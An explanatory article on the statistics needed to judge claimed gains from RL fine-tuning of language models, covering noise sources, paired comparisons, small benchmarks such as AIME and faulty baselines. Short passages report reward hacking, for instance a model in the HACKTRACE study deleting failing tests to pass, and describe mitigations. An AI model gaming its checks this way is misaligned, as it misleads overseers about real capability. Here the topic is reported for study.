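# Statistical standards for claiming gains in RL fine-tuning of language models

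## What is claimed when reinforcement learning improves a model

Reinforcement-learning (RL) fine-tuning is a stage of training in which a language model produces answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make higher-scoring answers more likely. Developers use it mainly for mathematics, programming and other work with checkable results, and researchers have published many variants. In a typical paper, researchers propose a new variant, train one model with it and another with an established method (the baseline), and give both models the same test. Suppose the test has 30 mathematics questions, and the new method scores 33% while the baseline scores 30%. The researchers conclude that their method improves mathematical reasoning.

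On 30 questions, scores of 33% and 30% are ten and nine correct answers, so the result depends on one question. Whether that difference is evidence of anything depends on what "improves" means. The word can mean at least three things here, and they require very different amounts of evidence.

### How the training works

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the model's answers. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name. It took an existing training method and replaced the second neural network, which estimated how good an answer was, with a checking function. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the model's final answer with the known one. For a programming problem, it runs the model's code on test cases. This score is the reward, and it is often 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

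A common algorithm for turning rewards into training is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model writes a whole group of answers to the same question. The training run in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used groups of 16. The program scores all of them, and the algorithm works out how far each answer's reward lies from the group's average:

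$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$ and $G$ is the size of the group. If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer gets a value of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update then makes answers with positive values more likely and the others less likely, within limits on how far one step may move the model. If all 16 answers are right, or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) aims to fix this weakness.

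During reinforcement learning, the model samples its answers at random, and the order of the questions is random too. Because the model learns from its own answers, an early chance difference can change what it samples and learns later. The run in *DeepSeek-R1* repeated this sampling over 10,400 training steps, with 512 answers in each.

A training run is one complete execution of a recipe (the algorithm, data and settings), and it produces one final model. The training seed is a number that fixes the run's random choices, such as the order of the data, so the same recipe with a different seed produces a different model. Few groups can afford to repeat full-scale runs often with different seeds. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on a single RL run for the larger model in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026).

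### Scores, rewards and hacks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for grading the answers, and a benchmark score is usually the share of questions a model solves. Since the model samples its answers, it may solve a question on one attempt and fail it on the next. Researchers therefore distinguish pass@1, the expected share of questions solved in one attempt, from avg@k, which estimates pass@1 by averaging over k sampled answers per question.

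Some gains in pass@1 are large enough to be convincing without statistics. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the average on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Statistics become necessary when researchers compare RL methods whose scores differ by a few points.

A model's reward can also rise without any improvement at the task if the model exploits a flaw in the scoring, which is called reward hacking. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model with 8 billion parameters solve programming problems in a setting where it could edit both its solution and the tests used to grade it. The model could pass by fixing its code or by deleting the test that exposed the bug, and a reward that depends only on passing is the same either way. As *The Verification Horizon* (2026) points out, tests of the final code can establish that it passes, but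 not that the model used legitimate means.

The hack rate is the share of a model's responses that exploit such a flaw, and a mitigation is a change to training meant to lower that rate. Jiang and colleagues built a detector that checks the model's internal states for signs of a shortcut, and lowered the reward when it found them. Xiaomi's engineers removed leftover files that revealed solutions, cut off network access, and set the reward to zero in confirmed cases of cheating.

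A claim that a mitigation works has the same form as the invented claim about 33% and 30%. Both are about the difference between the percentages for two arms (the conditions that an experiment compares). So the reasoning about test scores also applies to hack rates, with some complications about who decides what counts as a hack.

### Three claims behind one number

When one saved model answers ten of 30 questions correctly and another answers nine, the narrowest claim is that the first model beats the second on these 30 questions. The only randomness that matters for this claim is answer noise, the variation in a score that arises because a model samples different answers to the same question. If both models answered the same questions again, the result might be nine against ten. This uncertainty is easy to reduce, because it shrinks towards zero as one averages over more sampled answers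 to each question.

Occasionally this narrow claim is enough. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the examples of a driving-knowledge test with a published list of questions and of important open problems, where a solution is valuable whatever it implies about other problems. Solving 30 old competition questions matters only as evidence about how the model would do on other problems.

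Most readers want to know whether the model is better at the kind of question on the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. Another draw could favor either model. Question noise is the variation in a score that comes from using these questions and not others like them, and it remains even if each model always gives the same answers. Wang imagines a test of 100 true-or-false questions on which one model gets 50 right and another 52, with each always giving the same answers, so there is no answer noise. A fresh set of 100 questions would still typically move a score by about five, so the lead of two is no reason to trust the second model more.

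In Miller's framework the two kinds of noise simply add up. If a test has $n$ questions and the model answers each of them $K$ times, then

$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{\text{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right)$$

where $x$ is the model's true success rate on a question, which varies from question to question, and $\text{E}[\sigma^2]$ is the average variance of a single answer's mark around that rate. More answers per question shrink only the answer noise. More questions shrink both. Miller works through a case in which success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. Question noise then accounts for a third of the variance of a one-answer score, and no amount of resampling will remove that third.

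Even a secure result about questions of this kind is about two sets of model weights, not yet about reinforcement learning. A methods paper is meant to support the claim that its recipe beats the other and would do so again if somebody else ran both. That claim is also subject to run noise, the variation in score between training runs of the same recipe with different seeds.

Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, distinguished in this way between a model and the approach that produced it, and showed why the distinction matters. They trained the same neural network repeatedly, changing only the random numbers, and compared the resulting models in pairs with a standard significance test. Because every model came from the same approach, a valid test of approaches should find a significant difference in at most 5% of pairs.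 Their test found one in 11% to 34% of pairs, depending on the task. The test was valid for comparing models, and one model can really be better than another because its training run was lucky, but it is a mistake to attribute that difference to the approach.

A bigger benchmark does not make up for having too few training runs. A team that trains one model per recipe and tests both on 10,000 questions, with 64 answers to each, can measure the difference between those two models very precisely. But with only one run per recipe, it cannot estimate how much results vary between runs. Some researchers already plan for this. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) uses the training run as the unit of replication and counts several checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from one run as repeated measurements of that run, not as new evidence.

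### The statistical vocabulary

The usual statistical tools are all based on how much a result might vary if somebody repeated the experiment. The standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate over these imagined repetitions. For a score of 30% on 30 questions, each answered once, it is about 8 percentage points.

The three claims correspond to different kinds of repetition, which may involve new answers to the same questions, new questions as well, or new training runs in addition to both. The 8 points cover new questions and new answers but not new training runs, so a paper can report a correct standard error next to a claim that the standard error does not support.

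A paired comparison analyzes the differences between two arms on the same questions or the same seeds. In the invented case, the new model might have solved the nine questions that the baseline solved and one more, or it might have solved five that the baseline missed and missed four that the baseline solved. The totals are ten and nine either way, but the standard error of the difference is about 3 points in the first case and about 10 in the second. If only the totals are known, the standard error is 12 points. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, describe the same idea for training, which is to apply the change to copies of a model that share a seed with their unchanged counterparts and compare within each pair.

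A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a procedure that, over many repetitions, captures the true value 95% of the time. With large samples, it is roughly the estimate plus or minus two standard errors. The 95% is the procedure's success rate, not the probability that a particular published interval contains the true value. People often confuse the two. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies of how people read such results and found misunderstandings in every group, including researchers and teachers of statistics.

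Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, define the p-value as the probability of a test result at least as extreme as the observed one if every assumption behind the calculation were true. One of those assumptions is usually that the two arms do not differ. By convention, researchers call a result significant if the p-value is at most 0.05. Suppose one model solved five questions that the other missed, and the other solved four that the first missed. If the models were equally good, each of those nine questions would be like a coin toss, and nine tosses cannot split more evenly than five to four. The p-value is therefore 1, the highest possible.

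That does not show that the methods are equally good, because a test this small would often give this result even if one of them were clearly better. Power is the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a stated size. Miller calculates that a test needs about 970 questions to have 80% power to detect a true gap of 3 points, under the fairly favorable assumptions that there is no answer noise and that the two models largely agree on which questions are hard. By the same formula, a test with 30 questions has 80% power only if the true gap is at least about 17 points.

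All of this concerns random error, which varies between repetitions and averages out. Bias pushes the result in the same direction every time. If the researchers give the baseline a badly worded prompt, it will score too low on old and new questions, with every seed, and more data will only make the wrong number more precise. Lytsy and colleagues note that the success rate of confidence intervals holds only in the absence of bias. Greenland and colleagues stress that a small p-value doesn't show which assumption failed. It may be the assumption of no difference, or one about how the researchers ran the study or chose which results to present.

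An evaluator can even swap one kind of error for the other without noticing. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, and setting it to zero removes answer noise but can also shift the score. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test on which the model's chance of a right answer is spread evenly across questions, from one third to certainty. Sampled normally, the model averages 67%. At temperature zero it always gives its likelier answer and scores 75%, which is 8 points above its average in normal use.

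Reward hacking can produce the same kind of bias. A model that learns to delete failing tests will pass more often on new problems and in new samples, and the model in the next training run may well learn to do the same. Checks for chance can then all support the gain in the pass rate, even though the pass rate no longer measures whether the model can program.

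## How much a score on a small mathematics benchmark can move by chance

The AIME consists of two 15-question exams each year. A benchmark that uses one year's exams has 30 questions, each worth 3.3 percentage points, and papers on RL fine-tuning have relied heavily on such benchmarks. A short calculation shows how far chance can move a score on a test this small, and enough researchers have rerun their evaluations to check that calculation against data.

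### The noise in one score

Miller's formula for the variance of a benchmark score, which follows from the law of total variance, adds the question noise $\text{Var}(x)$ to the answer noise divided by $K$, the number of answers sampled per question, and divides the sum by the number of questions $n$. When each answer is marked 1 or 0, a question that the model solves with probability $x$ contributes a variance of $x(1-x)$ to the answer noise. This variance is zero if the model always or never solves the question and largest if it solves it half the time.

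To put numbers into the formula, one has to assume something about how the success rates vary. If they spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average of $x$ is 1/2 and the average of $x^2$ is 1/3, so

$$\text{Var}(x) = \tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{1}{12}, \qquad \text{E}[x(1-x)] = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{1}{6}$$

The two add up to 1/4, the variance of a coin toss, as they should for a model that scores 50%. On 30 questions, the standard error with one answer per question and with 64 is

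$$\sqrt{\frac{1/12 + 1/6}{30}} \approx 9.1 \text{ points}, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{1/12 + 1/384}{30}} \approx 5.4 \text{ points}$$

The same formula fills in the rest of this table, in percentage points:

| Answers per question | Answer noise alone, 30 questions | Standard error, 30 questions | Standard error, 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 9.1 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| 32 | 1.3 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
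| 64 | 0.9 | 5.4 | 1.3 |

Averaging over more answers per question helps most at the start. On 30 questions, going from one answer to eight lowers the standard error by more than 3 points, while going from eight to 64 lowers it by about another half a point. The question noise remains 5.3 points however many answers the model gives. If the claim is about questions of this kind and not just these 30, a 95% confidence interval around an avg@64 score still extends about 10 points in each direction.

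For about the same amount of computing, a test with more questions gives a much more precise score. Sampling 64 answers to each of 30 questions produces 1,920 answers and an error of 5.4 points, while sampling 4 answers to each of 500 questions produces 2,000 answers and an error of 1.6 points.

The correct standard error is the standard deviation of the 30 questions' average marks, divided by the square root of 30. Treating all 1,920 marks as independent observations gives a standard error of 1.1 points, about a fifth of the correct figure. Miller warns against this pooling because 64 answers to one question are not equivalent to answers to 64 different questions.

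The even spread was assumed for convenience. Real models tend to solve some questions nearly always and others nearly never. Wang found that a U-shaped distribution, Beta$(p, 1-p)$, fits the success rates on real benchmarks well, where $p$ is the model's overall score. Under that distribution, question noise and answer noise each contribute half of the total variance $p(1-p)$ of a single answer. For a model that scores 30% on 30 questions, with one answer per question, each source alone gives a standard error of 5.9 points, and the two together give 8.4.

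### What happens when people rerun the test

Rerunning a test on the same questions measures only answer noise, so it can check only that part of the calculation. In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) sampled 128 answers to every AIME 2024 question from one trained model with 1.5 billion parameters and split them into 16 evaluations of eight answers per question. The 16 scores averaged 27.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points. The even spread predicts a standard deviation of 2.6 points, and the U-shaped distribution predicts 2.0.

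In the same data, the amount of chance variation also depends heavily on the metric. Pass@8 counts a question as solved if at least one of eight answers is right, so the eight answers to each question are reduced to a single 1 or 0. Pass@8 scores computed from the same answers had a standard deviation of 5.5 points.

For avg@32, the even spread predicts answer noise of 1.3 points. Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, measured this noise while evaluating CANON, a method that trains a model towards its own majority answers. They scored each of three saved models on AIME 2024 under three evaluation seeds and found standard deviations of 0.7, 0.8 and 1.2 points. These results are consistent with the prediction, but the check is loose because a standard deviation from three values is uncertain by about half its size. They treated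 any gap of a point or less on a 30-question test as evaluation noise.

Scores on longer tests vary about as much as the formula predicts. *Jais 3*, a 2026 report on a family of Arabic-centered models, gives results from three evaluations of each model on every benchmark. The standard deviation averaged 3.1 points on its 100-question test, compared with the 3.5 that the U-shaped distribution predicts for a model that scores 50%. On the large benchmarks it was 0.2 points or less.

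Estimating noise from a few total scores discards the information in the marks on individual questions. In Wang's simulation with 100 questions and five answers to each, the estimate of answer noise from the five total scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from question-level marks. Publishing those marks therefore gives readers far more information than a mean and a "±".

Small deviations between reruns also don't show that a gain is reliable, because reruns don't measure question noise. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) reports standard deviations below 5 points on AIME over eight evaluations on the same questions, notes that its gains are much larger, and concludes that the results are statistically reliable. But question noise on 30 questions is at least as large as the deviation it reports.

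Question noise shows up only when the questions change. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) breaks down one system's AIME scores by year, with 16 answers per question. The same model scored 81.3% on the 2024 questions and 70.2% on the 2025 questions, and a check for overlap with the training data had removed nothing from either year. Answer noise alone gives that difference a standard error of only about 2 points. Including question noise raises the standard error to about 8 points, so an 11-point gap between the two years is unremarkable.

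### A sober look at published gains

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, re-evaluated the models behind published claims. They first ran nine open models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters 20 times each, changing only the evaluation seed. The tests were AIME 2024, MATH500 (500 questions) and a 40-question version of the 2023 AMC, an American competition easier than AIME.

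The paper reports that the standard deviation across seeds ranged "from 5 to 15 percentage points", but the upper figure cannot be a standard deviation. Random variation in a model's answers is largest when the model has a 50% chance of solving each question, and even then the standard deviation of the score is 9.1 points on 30 questions, 7.9 on 40 and 2.2 on 500. In the paper's later table of 33 models, the standard deviations on AIME 2024 range from 0 to 8.9 points, and 24 are below 5. The 15 points are most likely the gap between the best and worst of 20 runs. For 20 draws from a normal distribution, that gap averages 3.7 standard deviations, so a standard deviation of 4 points would produce a gap of about 15.

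The number of answers needed for a given precision grows with the square of the standard deviation, so someone who planned for a standard deviation of 15 points when it is actually 5 would sample nine times as many answers as needed. Still, a standard deviation of 5 points is enough to make a comparison unreliable. R1-Distill, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on the written reasoning of its larger R1, averaged 28.7% with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. A single evaluation of it could plausibly come out at 20% or 38%.

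Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds on small benchmarks. Ten is a reasonable number but not a threshold, since the noise in the average score falls gradually, with the square root of the number of runs. For R1-Distill, averaging ten runs reduces the noise from 4.8 points to 1.5.

For the re-evaluation, Hochlehnert and colleagues ran all the models on the same software and hardware, with sampling settings tuned for each model. They used ten seeds for AIME and AMC and three for the larger tests. These rows are a selection, with each indented model trained by RL from the one above it that is not indented:

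| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| – Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 | 84.1 ± 0.2 |
| – STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 86.6 ± 1.9 |
| – FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 87.9 ± 1.2 |
| – DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 20.7 ± 3.8 | 8.7 ± 3.9 | 64.3 ± 0.5 |
| – LIMR | 30.7 ± 3.2 | 7.8 ± 3.3 | 76.5 ± 0.4 |
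| – Oat-Zero | 28.0 ± 3.1 | 8.8 ± 2.5 | 79.4 ± 0.3 |

The "±" here is the standard deviation between single evaluations. The averages are more precise than that, by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$ for AIME. To compare two averages, one divides their difference by its standard error, which gives a z-score. Values beyond about 2 in either direction are significant by the usual convention. For Open-RS2 and DeepScaleR against R1-Distill on AIME 2024:

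$$z = \frac{31.3 - 28.7}{\sqrt{(7.7^2 + 4.8^2)/10}} \approx 0.9, \qquad z = \frac{37.0 - 28.7}{\sqrt{(6.6^2 + 4.8^2)/10}} \approx 3.2$$

So answer noise could easily explain Open-RS2's lead, but not DeepScaleR's. With one evaluation of each model, DeepScaleR's z-score would have been about 1, too low to distinguish a real gain of 8 points from noise. A single evaluation of each model can also exaggerate a lead. If Open-RS2's true lead is 2.6 points, it would show a lead of 10 points or more about one time in five.

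The Open-RS developers reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. Answer noise cannot explain a gap of 10 points here, because Hochlehnert and colleagues' inventory of evaluation settings lists 32 answers per question for the Open-RS models. At that number, answer noise in the difference between two scores is about 2 points. Differences in the baseline or the test settings are much more likely explanations.

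The paper concludes that most of the models trained with RL from R1-Distill show no meaningful improvement, with DeepScaleR the exception. The table supports a slightly more favorable reading. STILL-3's lead of 6 points on AIME 2024 has a z-score of about 2.6, calculated as above, yet the paper lists it among the models without significant gains. One of the paper's figures also compares the reported improvements with the spread of single evaluations of R1-Distill, which is too wide for judging averages over ten. RL clearly helped models that had not already learned from R1's reasoning. LIMR and Oat-Zero gained 12 and 15 points over Qwen2.5-Math on MATH500, where the noise is a point or two.

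These z-scores all compare saved models on 30 fixed questions. DeepScaleR's z-score of 3.2 means that its saved weights beat R1-Distill's on AIME 2024, and that rerunning the evaluation would very probably confirm this. The calculation leaves out question noise and run noise, so the result may not hold on other questions or for another model trained with DeepScaleR's recipe.

AIME 2025 offers a partial check on whether these leads depend on the choice of questions. DeepScaleR's lead there is 8.0 points, almost the same as on AIME 2024. The other leads shrank: FastCuRL's from 7.6 points to 4.7, STILL-3's from 6.0 to 1.7, Oat-Zero's from 7.3 to almost nothing, and LIMR's from 10.0 to slightly below zero. Hochlehnert and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the recipes had adapted to the older test in ways that do not carry over.

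That may well be right, since researchers had used AIME 2024 repeatedly while developing their methods. But the pattern is weaker evidence than the number of models suggests, because every model answered the same two sets of 30 questions. If the 2025 set happens to contain fewer questions of the kind RL helps with, all the RL models' scores will drop together, and five drops are then closer to one observation than to five.

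Hochlehnert and colleagues provide a useful contrast with models that learned by imitating written solutions (supervised fine-tuning). One of these, OpenThinker, led its baseline by 18 points on AIME 2024 and by 19 on AIME 2025. This makes it harder to attribute everything to the 2025 questions, but it does not rule them out as a cause, because supervised fine-tuning and RL may help with different questions.

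### Why pairing and averaging work together

The error of 5.4 points for an avg@64 score looks like bad news for anyone who wants to detect a gain of 3. Fortunately, researchers mostly want to know the difference between two models, and if both models answer the same questions, much of the question noise cancels. Hard questions pull both scores down. For models A and B, the variance of the difference between their scores is

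$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x_A - x_B) + \frac{\text{E}[\sigma_A^2] + \text{E}[\sigma_B^2]}{K}\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single mark on a given question. In the paired comparison, the question noise depends only on how much the two success rates differ from question to question. If the new method lifts every question by the same amount, it disappears entirely.

Answer noise adds up instead of cancelling, because the two models' answers are sampled independently of each other. Only sampling more answers reduces this noise.

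An example with 30 questions shows why one needs both. Suppose both models' success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, with a correlation of 0.9 between them. The standard error of the difference, in points, is then:

| Answers per question | Unpaired | Paired |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9 | 10.8 |
| 64 | 7.6 | 2.7 |

Pairing the two models' scores question by question barely reduces the error by itself, because the noise from sampling answers is much larger than the other noise. Averaging over several answers per question reduces the sampling noise, but without pairing, the error can't fall below the noise that the choice of questions adds to two separate scores. Using both methods cuts the error to about a fifth of its original size.

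The size of the benefit in practice depends on how similar real models are. To measure this, Wang used all-pairs comparison, which takes every pair of models with results on a benchmark, computes their paired difference on each question, and estimates the pair's question noise, answer noise and total noise. The published results cover more than 100,000 pairs.

Two regularities stand out. With one answer per question, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score on its own:

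$$\text{SE}(A - B) \approx \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Under the U-shaped distribution, the answer noise in each model's score has a variance of half of $p(1-p)$ per question. If two models have nearly the same success rate on each question, the question noise cancels and the two answer-noise variances add up to $p(1-p)$. Readers can use this to quickly check any published table. Two models that score around 30% on 30 questions, with one answer per question, have a paired standard error of about 8 points. A lead of one question is about 3 points, less than half the standard error.

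Paired answer noise also usually exceeds paired question noise. On MATH500, for which Wang had about 1,000 answers per question from each model, the standard error from questions was typically less than half of the standard error from answers. Averaging over more answers is therefore very worthwhile in a paired comparison, because it reduces the larger source of noise.

Wang calculates the gap needed for significance on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, when two models each solve about half of them. An unpaired comparison with one answer per problem needs a gap of 11 points. Either pairing the two models' results on each problem or averaging over several answers per problem reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

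The benefit is larger still when both models come from the same starting point, as they do in most RL experiments. Wang reanalyzed two training runs that began from the same checkpoint and were scored on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from real software projects. One run was ahead at every step, but every step was scored on the same 500 tasks, so the steady lead does not rule out question noise.

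An unpaired analysis found no meaningful difference between the runs. Pairing by question raised the z-score to 1.7, and averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. In these runs question noise was about a sixth of answer noise. With 36 answers per question, Wang calculates, the experiment could detect effects about a quarter as large as with one. (It would still be one training run against one.)

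Gkountouras and colleagues trained a model on 83 AMC questions without showing it the correct answers, then compared it with the original on AIME 2024, with 32 answers per question. The trained model scored 7.0 points higher, with a paired 95% confidence interval from 3.3 to 11.0, which implies a standard error of about 2 points. Under the even spread, an unpaired comparison would have had a standard error of nearly 8 points, too large to distinguish the gain from zero.

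Pairing helps less when the improvement is concentrated in a few questions. If a method turns four of 30 questions from never solved to always solved and leaves the rest unchanged, the score rises by 13.3 points, but the paired standard error is 6.2 points. Sampling more answers per question does not reduce that error, because a fresh set of 30 questions might contain two such questions, or seven. In the CANON experiments, training directly on the AIME 2024 questions gave a larger gain of 12.1 points but also a much wider interval, from 5.3 to 19.8.

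Wang gives an example of two models answering 100 true-or-false questions, one with a 60% chance of being right on each question and the other with a 61% chance. Averaging over enough answers would make this difference statistically significant, and would do the same for a difference of a hundredth of a point. Yet both models would score 100% if they could answer each question many times and go with the majority. Statistical significance doesn't show whether a gain is big enough to matter, so researchers need to decide that separately.

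### Small benchmarks in late 2026

Top models have saturated AIME. The best score on Vals AI's *AIME* leaderboard had reached 98.1% by April 2026, and two more models had scored 96.9%. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models.

Well before that, the ranking of the best models depended on only a few questions. When GPT-5 was OpenAI's newest model, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, sorted competition problems by difficulty. Several models already scored above 95% at each of the easier levels. Only four AIME problems were at the next level up, where GPT-5 had the top score of 69%.

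Small models still have room to improve on the AIME, and they are what most academic groups can afford to train. The 4-billion-parameter model that Gkountouras and colleagues started from scored 36% on AIME 2026. Methods papers therefore still use the AIME, often with a newer year's questions and more answers per question. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026), for example, reports averages over 32 runs on AIME 2025 and 2026. This greatly reduces the noise from sampling answers but doesn't reduce the noise from using a small set of questions.

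The main reason for moving to newer competitions is contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on new competitions as soon as the problems come out, found strong signs of contamination in AIME 2024. The model that gained 7.0 points on AIME 2024 after training on AMC questions gained 2.5 on AIME 2025 and 1.0 on AIME 2026. Contamination or question noise could explain the smaller gains on the newer tests, and three tests of about 30 questions each are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

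Fresh tests also tend to be small, because a competition only produces so many problems a year:

- *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, uses AIME 2025 together with 33 problems from the February 2026 round of the Harvard–MIT tournament.
- *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) adds two harder sets from MathArena, with 12 and 48 problems, and averages over eight answers. On 12 problems, question noise under the even spread is 8.3 points, which is also what one problem is worth.

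Some researchers pool several years of questions instead, which reduces the standard error, but older questions are more likely to overlap with the data used to develop the model. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* combines 135 AIME questions from 2022 to 2026, which lowers the standard error to about 2.6 points with 16 answers per question. However, 55 of those questions overlapped with the training or validation data. Removing them leaves 80 questions, only six of them from 2022 and 2023, and raises the standard error to about 3.4 points.

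The strongest models are now tested on research mathematics. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes 68 problems associated with Paul Erdős, all open as of August 2026. A system has to produce a computer-checkable proof or disproof of each one within a fixed budget. The second round of First Proof had ten research-level questions, and *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reported that the best system got six or seven right.

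Ranking two systems by how many open theorems they prove requires error bars, even though a single proof does not. With ten questions and a score of 65%, the standard error is about 15 points.

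## Faulty baselines and test settings

Averaging over more answers, questions and seeds reduces random error but does nothing about bias. Suppose an unsuitable prompt lowers the baseline's score by 2 points and leaves the new method's score alone. The measured gain is then 2 points too large on average. If $b$ is the bias and $s$ is the standard error from one round of evaluation, the typical error after $m$ rounds is

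$$\sqrt{b^2 + s^2/m}$$

which never falls below $b$. If $s$ is also 2 points, a 95% confidence interval from one round contains the true gain about 83% of the time. After 16 rounds the standard error is only 0.5 points, and the interval contains the true gain about 2% of the time.

### Baselines that scored too low

In 2025 several widely shared papers reported that RL could improve mathematical reasoning with a single training example, with the model's own confidence as the reward, or even with random rewards. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) compared the pre-RL scores in seven such papers with official scores from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, or with standardized scores from Hochlehnert and colleagues. Most of the papers had reported pre-RL scores that were much too low. In quite a few cases, the reported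 score after RL was lower than the official or standardized score for the model before RL.

In one of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models with correct, incorrect and random rewards. Another used a single training example, and its scores below come from *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, a summary of the critique by Baobao Algorithm Notes. The table also includes *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which was not among the seven but has the same problem. All scores are percentages on MATH500, and the re-measured baselines are from Hochlehnert and colleagues.

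| Study and reward | Model | Reported baseline | Re-measured baseline | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, correct | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 49.4 | 64.3 | 78.5 |
| Shao and colleagues, random | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 49.4 | 64.3 | 70.8 |
| One training example | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 36.0 | 51.7 | 73.6 |
| Wu and colleagues, correct | Qwen2.5 7B | 40.8 | 64.6 | 71.0 |
| Wu and colleagues, random | Qwen2.5 7B | 40.8 | 64.6 | 57.5 |

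With the re-measured baselines, Shao and colleagues' gain from random rewards shrinks from 21 points to 6 or 7, and Wu and colleagues' gain of 17 points becomes a loss of 7.

This subtraction is not entirely fair, because the scores before and after RL come from different test setups. A better setup might have raised the later scores too. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that Qwen's official evaluation put worked examples in the prompt. They reply that RL should at least beat an improvement that requires no training.

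Shao and colleagues' own appendix helps to settle the matter. They tested the untrained Qwen2.5-Math 7B with five prompts:

| Prompt | MATH500 score | Answers the grader could read |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4 | 78.9% |
| "Math Problem:" | 55.8 | 72.1% |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues' | 61.6 | 93.1% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo's | 63.2 | 85.4% |
| Latin placeholder text | 68.8 | 84.1% |

Switching from the default prompt to the one Hochlehnert and colleagues used accounts for 12 of the 15 points between the two baselines. After RL, models trained with three of these prompts (the default, "Math Problem:" and SimpleRL-Zoo's) reached similar scores, so the prompt mostly changed the starting point. Using one setup before and after RL, Hochlehnert and colleagues measured a 15-point gain for Oat-Zero on the same model and test. The true gain from RL with correct rewards is therefore probably closer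 to 15 points than to the 29 that Shao and colleagues reported.

The placeholder text raised the score by 19.4 points without training, nearly as much as random rewards did. Other meaningless text did not always help, so this choice of text was lucky, but the result shows how much of the apparent gain was available without RL.

The criticized researchers accept much of this. The Spurious Rewards team writes in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that sensitivity to prompts leads papers to report different baselines, but maintains that its results hold across several prompts. In February 2026, Shao and colleagues revised their abstract to say that gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

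Reported scores after RL can also be inaccurate. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu et al., 2025) retested seven RL-trained models with 32 answers per question. Open-RS3 fell from a reported 46.7% on AIME 2024 to 30.9%, and STILL-3 from 39.3% to 31.5%. Six of the seven AIME 2024 scores were lower on the retest, but five of the seven scores on other tests were higher. Different test setups alone would not obviously produce that pattern. Since AIME 2024 was the field's preferred test for headline results, researchers may have chosen the settings or checkpoints that scored best on it.

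Tu and colleagues also warn about papers that give the trained model more attempts than the baseline. A model that gets 32 attempts and needs only one correct answer will score higher than an equally good model that gets one attempt.

### Decoding, prompts and hardware

Hochlehnert and colleagues measured how much a score can change when only the test settings change. Two of these settings, temperature and top-p, control how the model samples its answers. Top-p restricts each choice to the most likely words whose probabilities add up to p.

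| Setting | Variation tested | Largest difference reported |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0 to 1 | 15 points |
| Top-p | 0 to 1 | 8 points |
| GPU cluster | five clusters | 8 points |
| Evaluation software | two frameworks | 4.5 points |

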